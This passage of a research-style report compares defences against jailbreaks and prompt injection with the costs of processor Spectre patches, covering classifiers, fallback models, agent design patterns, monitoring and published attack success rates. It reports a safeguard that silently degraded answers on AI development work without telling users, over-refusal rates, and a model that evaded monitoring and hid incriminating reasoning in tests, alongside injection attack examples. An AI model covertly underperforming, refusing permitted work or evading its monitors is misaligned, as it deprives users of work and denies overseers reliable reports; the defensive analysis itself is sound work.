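| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe followed by classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the rate in the last row is based on a single vulnerability, so a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per 1,000. That range includes the rate of the oldest system. The tests also differed in the models being protected, the questions and the payments.

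No red-teamer found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions in that much detail. Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no such attack on the two-classifier system either, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. This suggests that the classifiers make a universal jailbreak hard to find, which is useful protection against anyone who lacks the time or skill.

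Two of the attacks that got past the older classifiers also made the guarded model much worse at science. Its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Harmful answers from a model weakened this much are less useful to an attacker. But the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

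### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A stricter classifier misses fewer attacks but annoys more legitimate users. Anthropic eased this conflict in Claude Fable 5 by rerouting flagged requests instead of blocking them. According to Anthropic, requests that the classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor) went at launch to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user received a notice. Because most people with a harmless question still got a good answer, Anthropic could set the classifiers to be cautious. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

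Anthropic runs the classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that companies building products on Fable 5 can arrange the switch on Anthropic's servers or in their own software.

The classifiers include a safety margin, so they deliberately catch some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. At launch the margin covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules with outside experts and retrained the classifier in August, which reduced the number of biology requests falling back to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic later also loosened the cybersecurity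 limits, allowing Fable 5.1 to do some work on finding vulnerabilities.

One safeguard initially made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, without notifying users. Willison (2026) drew attention to it the day after launch in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best work and has no reason to report a mistake. Anthropic later changed this safeguard so that it also switches to an Opus model.

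Before launch, participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on attacks and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Within days of the release, Amazon's researchers found a narrower way past the cybersecurity safeguards. A fallback model also protects the public only to the extent that it lacks the dangerous skill, so Anthropic has to check for that skill again each time it switches to a better fallback model.

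These classifiers screen for dangerous subjects such as virology, so they do little against most prompt injections. An injected instruction to forward a confidential contract, for example, looks like ordinary office work.

### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

David C advises developers to focus more on limits outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it. An attacker who can steer the model has, at worst, the equivalent of direct access to its tools. Limits need to cover only the actions those tools can perform, which the developer can list and test in advance, whereas a filter must correctly classify an endless variety of texts.

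He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from a party, the model's privileges drop to that party's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's files, so the assistant should have no right to search them while processing that email. For the rule to work, the privileges must drop before the text enters the model and stay reduced for as long as the text can influence what the model does.

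Dropping all privileges would make many assistants useless, so researchers have looked for designs that preserve more of their abilities. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

Suppose a user writes, "send today's schedule to my boss." Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the model plans two steps before it reads anything else: open today's calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, so an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email.

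The dual LLM pattern splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which processes that text but has no tools. The quarantined model's results go into a named container, and the privileged model can instruct the software to send the container's contents without receiving them itself.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this further by having a model turn the user's trusted request into a short program, which fixes the steps and the order in which data moves between them. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can enforce a rule such as "never send a private file to an address that came from someone else's email", however persuasive that email was. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks information flow to block injections deterministically.

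Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns in all.

| Pattern | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Requests that the developer did not foresee go unanswered |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses the steps before it reads outside text | Outside text can alter what goes into a step, such as the body of an email |
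| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still get itself sorted wrongly |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never receives untrusted text | The quarantined model can return altered text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives | Outside text can still alter the data that the program handles |
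| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt can influence the action chosen before the deletion |

The patterns suit tasks that someone can plan in advance. They work less well when each step depends on the result of the previous one, as it often does in research or programming. Even a fixed set of harmless-looking steps can be dangerous in combination. For example, an assistant allowed only to find and move files could move private files to a public folder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

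A deterministic limit also protects only against the attack it was written for, and only if its code is correct. After a researcher showed that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route and then looked for similar ones, including certain untrusted links. The EchoLeak attack still got data past a link filter.

### Asking the user, and turning features off

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls checking a risky action with the user the last line of defence. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and press send. This adds little work at a desk, where people expect to read a message before sending it. On a smartwatch or through a voice interface, checking the text properly is much harder.

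Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful reader can miss stolen data that an attacker has hidden in a draft so that it doesn't show on the screen. Skipping confirmation for messages to colleagues is risky even though the data stays inside the company, because an attacker may want to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. Confirmation is more useful if developers save it for a few important actions and show exactly what will go where.

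People with unusually sensitive work can give up features for more protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that turns off or limits live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and connections to outside services. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request carries a user's data out of OpenAI's network. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June, though it says most users do not need it.

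Lockdown Mode blocks ways for data to leave, but a stored web page can still contain a planted instruction that distorts the answer. Administrators can also allow selected apps in Lockdown Mode, and each exception may give data another way out. Users can choose to leave the risky features on, and OpenAI adds an "Elevated Risk" label that explains the danger.

### Logging and response

Attackers rarely succeed on the first try. David C therefore recommends recording tool use, calls to other software and possibly all of the model's input and output. A series of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an injection. Somebody with the authority to revoke the assistant's access also has to watch for those signs.

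Logs are most useful against jailbreaks that take many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to find attacks that can't be detected from a single request. It accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them on a large scale.

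OpenAI monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, mainly to catch the model misbehaving on its own initiative. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests where OpenAI instructed it to, and it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Developers should therefore log an assistant's actions as well as its written reasoning.

Monitoring can stop an attacker from using the same method on the next employee, but it can't bring back a file that has already left the company.

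### One email through the layers

Suppose an employee asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can search her files and send messages. One of the emails is from a stranger, who asks the assistant to forward the company's salary file to an outside address.

1. An injection detector scans the email and may remove it. If the detector misses it, the text reaches the model, but nothing has left the company.
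2. The application marks the email as outside text. If the marking has no effect, the model has less evidence that the request came from a stranger, and its training has to make up for that.
3. Training makes the model likely to mention the request in its summary without acting on it. If training fails, the model tries to find and send the file. From here on, only measures outside the model can stop it.
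4. The employee asked for a summary, so the plan includes reading email and writing text but no sending. The software rejects the attempt. If the developer gave the assistant permanent permission to send messages, this protection is missing.
5. The software asks the employee to approve a message to an unfamiliar address with the salary file attached. If she clicks "yes" without looking, the file is gone.
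6. The log records the search, the address and the approval, and an alert reaches the security team. Without the log, the company may not find out, and the stranger can try the same email on her colleagues.

The fourth layer is the strongest here because a summary never requires sending anything. If she had instead written "do what this email asks," she would have authorised the assistant to follow the message. Marking and ranking would then do little to make the model refuse, and the plan might have to include sending a file. Tracking where the data came from would still help. Because the address came from the stranger, the software could refuse to send a confidential file there or prompt her for approval first, in which case the outcome would depend on how carefully she read the prompt.

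### When layers fail together

With six layers, it is easy to assume that an attack has almost no chance. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. The chance that both miss the same attack is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the failures are independent, the second filter still misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, and the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the same attacks defeat both filters, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and the joint rate is 10%. In between, it depends on the correlation *r* between the two filters' misses. For two filters with the same miss rate *p*,

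P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the rate under independence.

Guo and colleagues added a monitor to their trained model to check its answers for broken rules, using a copy of the same model as the monitor. The share of tasks on which human attackers succeeded fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. An independent monitor that missed one successful attack in ten would have cut it to about 1.2%. The comparison is rough, because the attackers had dozens of attempts at each task and could adapt to the monitor, but a copy of a model is likely to share many of its blind spots. The monitor was still worth having, because when the researchers trained an automated attacker against the model, the attacker's success rate rose more slowly with the monitor in place.

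Layers work better together when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their probe and their external classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe, which uses the guarded model's internal values, agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of examples, so the benefit seems to have come from the difference in what they examined.

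These figures describe a particular set of attacks, and an attacker can look for others. Someone who knows about both filters will search for the rare message that defeats both. A limit on tools adds more protection than a third filter would, because no message can give an assistant a permission it doesn't have. The limit also needs to be independent of the other limits. If an email rule and a file-sharing rule use the same list of trusted addresses, one wrong entry lets an attacker past both.

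Even layers with separate weaknesses can all fall to one attack, as Microsoft's three safeguards did to EchoLeak.

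## Counting what mitigations cost and who pays

Every layer of defence uses computing time, stops some legitimate work or interrupts someone, even when nobody is attacking. Software makers and researchers have spent years measuring these effects for processor defences. Their results depend heavily on what the computer was doing, so no single figure describes the overhead of the Spectre and Meltdown patches.

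### What the processor patches cost

*Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) measured the slowdown from mitigations on eight processor designs from 2014 to 2021, five from Intel and three from AMD. Behrens's MIT doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), describes the work in full.

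The researchers ran Linux on each machine with its default mitigations, then switched these off one after another and recorded the change in speed. They did the same with the protections in the Firefox browser. The machines differed in many other ways, including the number of cores, which ranged from 2 to 32, so the researchers mainly compared each machine's results with its own. Two runs of the same test could differ by a couple of percent, about as much as some of the effects they wanted to measure, so they repeated each test until the average was precise enough.

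Most mitigations add work when the processor crosses a security boundary, so the researchers chose tests that cross different boundaries and one that rarely crosses any.

| Type of work | Boundary it crosses | Slowdown from default mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the operating system | Program and kernel | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
| JavaScript in Firefox | One website's code and another's data | 15–25% across the generations |
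| Virtual machines | Guest and host | Too small to separate from random variation |
| Heavy calculation in one program | Almost none | Usually within 0.5%, never more than 2% |

The overhead of operating system requests fell because new chips no longer needed the slowest patches. On the two oldest Intel designs, each switch of page tables to block Meltdown took about 200 clock cycles, and every request needed one switch on entering the kernel and another on leaving. The instructions that enter and leave the kernel took only about 90 cycles together. A defence against a later group of attacks cleared small buffers inside the processor before returning to the program, which took roughly another 500 cycles. The newest Intel chips in the study were not vulnerable to Meltdown or the later attacks, so Linux skipped both steps. Behrens found that, with one main exception, the mitigations themselves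 had not become much faster.

A few mitigations caused most of the slowdown. Page-table switching alone slowed the operating system test by around 10% on the vulnerable machines, while most of the other mitigations had no measurable effect.

Browsers did not benefit in the same way, because new chips still guess the outcome of safety checks and run ahead before the checks finish. Firefox therefore has to add its own protection to the code it generates for web pages. Masking list positions slowed it by about 4%, and a similar check on the types of objects slowed it by about 6%. Much of the remaining slowdown came from a processor setting that blocks another early variant of Spectre. Linux stopped applying that setting to Firefox by default in January 2022, so a later test could show a smaller slowdown even if the chips had not improved.

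These results are for the default protection, which was incomplete. On chips that needed their buffers cleared, full protection also required turning off hyper-threading. Linux developers left it on because they considered the risk acceptable given the speed that would be lost. In *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, Shahid and Weisse (2022) put the overhead of completely protecting virtual machines much higher than the MIT results might suggest. This would require clearing several buffers very frequently and pausing neighbouring cores, with an overhead the two Google engineers called "unacceptable in realistic scenarios". They were promoting a lower-overhead alternative of their own, but their finding is compatible with the MIT results because the MIT researchers tested only the default settings.

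Measuring a computer's speed with mitigations on and off also misses the slowdown from mitigations that can't be switched off. A reader of the Linux news site LWN (2025) gave as examples the protections that a compiler builds into a program and changes to microcode. Another reader replied that speculative execution may still have gained users more speed than the patches took away. That is plausible, but people who bought a computer for the speed it had before the patches still lost some of that speed.

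### Measurements from 2026

Behrens was optimistic in 2022 because the attacks discovered in the previous few years could be mitigated with little loss of performance or had quickly received hardware fixes. More recent measurements give less reason for optimism.

Bernat (2026), in *Performance evolution of route lookup on Linux*, timed how long an AMD server chip took to decide where to send a network packet. A mitigation that arrived in Linux 6.5 adds about 20 cycles each time a function finishes and returns. Looking up an address in IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, takes about 25 function calls, so the expected delay at 2.4 billion cycles per second is

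25 × 20 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 208 nanoseconds.

Bernat measured a slowdown of about 200 nanoseconds in IPv6 lookups, which cancelled every improvement since version 4.15. Lookups in the older IPv4 system, which need only about four calls, slowed by 30 nanoseconds. The slowdown would probably have been smaller if a server firmware setting had not kept a newer hardware protection switched off.

Owners can also lose speed after buying a machine. Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* reports that an Intel laptop chip ran at 93% of its launch performance after two years of Linux updates. In follow-up tests, a Spectre mitigation issued after the launch measurably slowed a number of workloads, though this does not show that it caused the whole loss. In browsers, the VUSec variant that Kovacs reported in September 2026 targets the compilers that turn web page code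 into machine instructions, so browser makers still have reason to spend resources on protection there.

### Turning a slowdown into a bill

If a job takes 30% longer to run, a company that rented a server for 100 hours at $2 an hour now needs 130 hours and pays $260 instead of $200. If it still rents the server for only 100 hours, it completes 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, of the work. A 20% drop in a benchmark score means a 25% increase in running time, because the same work takes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as long.

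Few real programs spend all their time on the affected operations. Suppose a program spends a fifth of its time on operating system requests, and these now take 30% longer. The total becomes

0.8 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.06,

an increase of 6%. If the server has idle capacity, the company may pay nothing extra. If the server was already full at busy times, 6% could be enough to require another one.

Cloud customers usually pay for this extra machine time. In the MIT tests, the host's mitigations hardly slowed the guests, so most of the measurable slowdown on a rented server probably comes from mitigations in the customer's own operating system. The cloud provider gives up some capacity when it keeps customers from sharing cores. People who own their computers wait longer for their work to finish. The chip maker pays to develop the fixes and may lose sales, but it does not pay for the extra machine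 time.

Better design can reduce the slowdown from mitigations without giving up protection. Behrens built an experimental kernel called Ward, which keeps other programs' secrets inaccessible during many ordinary requests and can then skip the slow mitigation steps. On an older Intel chip, standard mitigations slowed a common command for checking the state of a software project by 24.6%. Ward reduced the slowdown to 11.2% but used some extra memory.

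### The computing cost of AI safeguards

Anthropic's first classifiers against jailbreaks added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. According to Anthropic, the 2026 version adds about 1%.

The saving came mainly from examining fewer conversations with the expensive classifier. Call the cost of running that classifier on everything 1. An intermediate design first screened all traffic with a model a third as expensive and passed on about 10%, so it cost

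1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43.

Screening accounted for about 77% of the intermediate design's compute. The final design screens with a probe instead. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. If the probe uses almost no compute and forwards 5.5% of traffic, the final design's compute is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the intermediate design's. This matches the reduction the researchers report.

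The 1% overhead applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. A developer who used the same second-stage classifier with a much smaller model would have a higher percentage overhead, because the model itself would cost less to run. Overhead percentages from different products are therefore hard to compare.

CaMeL, a design that limits what an agent can do, turns the user's request into a program before the model reads any outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and typically used nearly three times as many tokens. AI companies usually charge by the token, so the application's developer pays for the extra tokens or passes the cost on to customers.

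The lost tasks may matter more than the extra tokens. CaMeL scored seven points below the undefended system's 84, which means it completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. When CaMeL cannot finish a job, the user has to do it by hand or give it to a less protected assistant. For a bank transfer, a guarantee about where the money can go may justify that inconvenience. An agent that only summarises public news has much less to gain from such a guarantee.

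### Harmless requests that set off the filter

Classifiers also block some legitimate work. Anthropic's first classifiers, published in 2025, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this was about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

Anthropic describes the 2026 system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third in a comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own implementation of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final system, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more computing. The final system needs the least computing of the four.

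Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless requests, rates close to those of Anthropic's first version. It would catch 95 attacks and wrongly flag about 4,000 harmless requests.

- Attacks caught: 0.95 × 100 = 95
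- Harmless requests flagged: 0.004 × 999,900 ≈ 4,000
- Total flagged: about 4,095

Only 95 of the 4,095 flagged requests, or 2.3%, are attacks. The classifier stops about 42 harmless requests for each attack it catches, and it still misses five of the 100 attacks. If attacks were ten times rarer, only about 0.2% of the requests flagged by the same classifier would be attacks.

A blocked request is therefore usually innocent, and a service that suspended accounts after a single flag would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. Reviewing 4,095 flagged requests at five minutes each takes about 341 hours, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 40 false alarms may not look closely at the next request. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the number of flagged requests falls to about 595, of which 16% are attacks, and the review takes about 50 hours.

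A developer can catch a few more attacks by lowering the alarm threshold, but only five are still being missed. If the change doubles the false alarm rate, it also blocks another 4,000 harmless requests. That may still be worthwhile if one missed attack could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for a filter that keeps a shopping assistant from telling rude jokes.

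Looking for repeated flags from one account helps, since a persistent attacker will usually set off the classifier many times. Anthropic's researchers suggest investigating repeatedly flagged users more carefully. But a toxicologist who is wrongly flagged because of her subject will probably be wrongly flagged again, so two flags are much weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if false alarms were independent.

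Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive, but only where this fallback is set up. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's own apps switch models automatically, but the API does not by default. If a company building on Fable 5 does not set up a fallback, some of its customers' requests will fail.

### Why averages mislead

An average includes people who never ask about anything the classifier flags as risky, so it can understate the effect on those who do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 with fallback to a weaker model turned on, then recalculated the results with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.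 About 40% of the correct answers on that test had come from the weaker model.

A buyer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the safeguards barely reduce performance, but a chemist could reasonably conclude that she was paying for one model and often getting another. A classifier that uses less compute may not help her, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

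Average slowdowns from processor mitigations hide similar differences. On the older Intel chip used to test Ward, standard mitigations slowed a set of 30 operating system tasks by a median of 19%, but the worst-affected task took nearly seven times as long. Whether users notice depends on how often their programs perform that task.

The unit of measurement can also be misleading. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that this is a comfortable figure for a short conversation but means something different for an eight-hour autonomous job. Suppose each request has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, and a job makes 500 requests. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

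1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

In practice, alarms cluster by subject, so a job in security research may have dozens while many other jobs have none. If a job stops at the first alarm and nobody is watching, one false alarm can waste a night's work. Developers of long-running agents therefore need to know what share of jobs is interrupted, preferably for each kind of work.

The drawbacks of a mitigation can change after a product's release, just as the Meteor Lake laptops became slower. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false alarms while the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes an attempt to reduce false alarms by also considering how much the company trusts an account. This should help established customers, but a new user who asks the same harmless question may get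 more false alarms.

### The cost of asking for approval

Confirmation prompts use almost no computing power, so the time they take from users can easily go uncounted. Suppose an AI assistant asks an employee to approve 20 actions a day, and she spends ten seconds on each. She loses only a little over three minutes a day, but a company with 1,000 such employees loses about 56 hours.

Lost attention is harder to measure than lost time. If one prompt in 10,000 comes from an attack, a user who sees 20 prompts each working day will meet one about every 500 working days, or roughly every two years. By then she will have approved thousands of harmless actions and become used to answering "yes". Prompting her only for a few actions that are hard to undo would reduce the loss of both time and attention.

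### Who pays, and why people turn protections off

The person who pays for a mitigation is often not the person it protects.

| Cost | Who bears it first | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Slower operating system requests on a rented server | Cloud customer | The same customer |
| Capacity lost by keeping customers on separate cores | Cloud provider | Other customers |
| Slower web pages | Person browsing | The same person |
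| Computing power for jailbreak classifiers | AI developer | The public |
| Harmless requests refused or sent to a weaker model | User | The public |
| Extra tokens for CaMeL-style designs | Application developer | The user and the user's employer |
| Tasks the agent cannot finish, and approval prompts | User | The user and the user's employer |

People have more reason to tolerate a safeguard that protects their own data. An office worker might accept a confirmation prompt before her AI assistant sends a file, because the file could be hers. A biologist whose question is redirected to a weaker model gets no such benefit, because that safeguard is there to stop someone else. He can switch to a competitor with looser filters or run an open-weight model with none. The developer then loses a customer, and the public is no safer from malicious users who do the same.

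The benefit of a protection is also hard to notice, because it consists of attacks that don't happen, while users feel the delay every day. A reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, mentions that gamers have long cursed the patches. Someone whose computer runs only trusted programs may reasonably want the speed back, but a setting chosen for that computer can end up on a shared server.

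The practical drawbacks of a mitigation also affect security before a product ships. Linux developers chose retpoline for its speed, and it later turned out to be incomplete. No participant found a universal jailbreak for an early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, but Anthropic thought the prototype might be too expensive and refuse too often to be practical for customers. Reducing the expense and the refusals made the defence usable outside the laboratory.

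## Testing whether mitigations hold

A developer that has implemented a mitigation still has to find out whether it works. Chip makers released several defences against Spectre that others later showed to be incomplete, in one case after four years.

### Processor defences that outsiders found incomplete

In March 2022 VUSec, at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, published an attack called Branch History Injection. It exploits the branch history that programs and the kernel still share under Intel's enhanced IBRS and a similar protection from Arm. VUSec used it to read kernel memory on Intel processors with enhanced IBRS. The demonstration relied on a Linux feature that lets ordinary users run small programs inside the kernel, so Intel advised disabling the feature for those users. Two years later VUSec showed that the attack could work without it.

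Also in March 2022, Intel researchers reported a flaw in a defence that AMD had recommended since 2018 as an alternative to retpoline. The defence was supposed to ensure that a misled processor corrected itself before it could do anything harmful. The researchers found that the correction sometimes came too late, and AMD told its customers to use ordinary retpoline instead.

VMScape, an attack published by ETH Zurich in September 2025, crosses the boundary between a rented virtual machine and its host. Existing defences protected the host's kernel, but the processor did not fully separate the customer's predictions from those of the ordinary program on the host that manages each virtual machine. A malicious customer could read that program's secrets on several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. Branch Target Reuse, VUSec's attack on browser compilers, followed a year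 later.

These researchers worked with processors that anyone can buy. Outsiders' share of such discoveries is probably smaller than it appears in the public record, because a company can quietly fix a gap it finds in its own product. Even so, outsiders found gaps that the makers had missed for years.

Each defence depended on an assumption, for example that separating the kernel's record of jump destinations was enough, or that the kernel was the only part of the host that needed protecting. If a maker publishes its assumptions, outsiders can test them directly instead of first having to work out what the protection is supposed to prevent. Attackers can read the published assumptions too, but they can also buy the processor and test it themselves.

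### Attack rates for current AI models

AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. An attack success rate means little unless the card also gives the kind of work the model was doing (such as browsing or coding), the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. VentureBeat compared several cards in early 2026 and found all three details in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not break them down this way, and Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only improvements over earlier models.

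Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its injections as it goes. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards, mainly classifiers that detect likely injections and alert the model, lowered these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%. The 200-attempt rates fit a test of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic gives for its later computer-use test, so the safeguards apparently stopped the attacker in three more of the 14.

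In coding, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. The computer-use test used different scenarios and an attacker that Gray Swan had strengthened for computer use, although VentureBeat describes its result as what happens when someone moves "that same attack" to another surface.

Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a fixed set of 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan built the set with government institutes and several AI developers, choosing attacks that had worked on more than one model. The set covers 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. Without extra safeguards, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, but Gray Swan tested it through OpenAI's public service, which may include additional safeguards.

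OpenAI's tests separate direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rate, about 75 times as high, is the relevant one for a company whose assistant reads strangers' email. Indirect results also vary with the route of attack. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Sol scored 1.000 out of 1 in OpenAI's June card for attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 when the model was calling functions in other software.

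OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol's resistance to direct attacks was 99.99%, a failure rate of 0.01%. For indirect attacks, the failure rate was 2.87% for Sol and 4.20% for Luna. Cross took these two figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its card, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, and according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its card covers prompt injection in agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A rate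 measured on Mythos 5.2 may therefore not apply to Fable 5.2.

### Figures that cannot be compared

These numbers come from different tests, so they can't be put in one ranking. Even two published figures for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after the same number of attempts. Between the two publications, Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors, and Anthropic stopped counting direct attacks.

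Even the ranking of models can depend on the test, as it does for the three GPT-5.6 models. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna had the lowest failure rate at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. The order is reversed on the fixed set from Gray Swan, where after 15 attempts attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

The same model name can also cover different versions. On August 6, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version scored a perfect 1.000 against known injections through connectors. This does not contradict the 3.77%, which came from different attacks and was published before the new version. A change in the test could explain either the apparent improvement from 3.77% to GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% or Luna's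 apparent worsening from 2.94% to 4.20%. OpenAI warns that scores on its harmful-content tests are generally not directly comparable between cards, because graders, data and methods change. The same changes can affect injection tests.

Safeguards can also change which model an attack reaches. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model that the safeguards had switched to. Testing only the main model would have missed all of them.

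Figures from one test are much safer to compare when the attacker, scenarios and settings are the same. In the July card, for example, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on the fixed set was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception even within that test, because the set includes attacks that people developed against it in the competition that supplied them.

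### What happens after many attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For Opus 5 on the fixed set, *p* is 0.2% and *k* is 15, which gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest *p* that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is usually much larger at higher *p* or *k*.

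| Model and test, without extra safeguards unless noted | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, fixed set | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed set, public service | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, computer use, Shade | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, Shade | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

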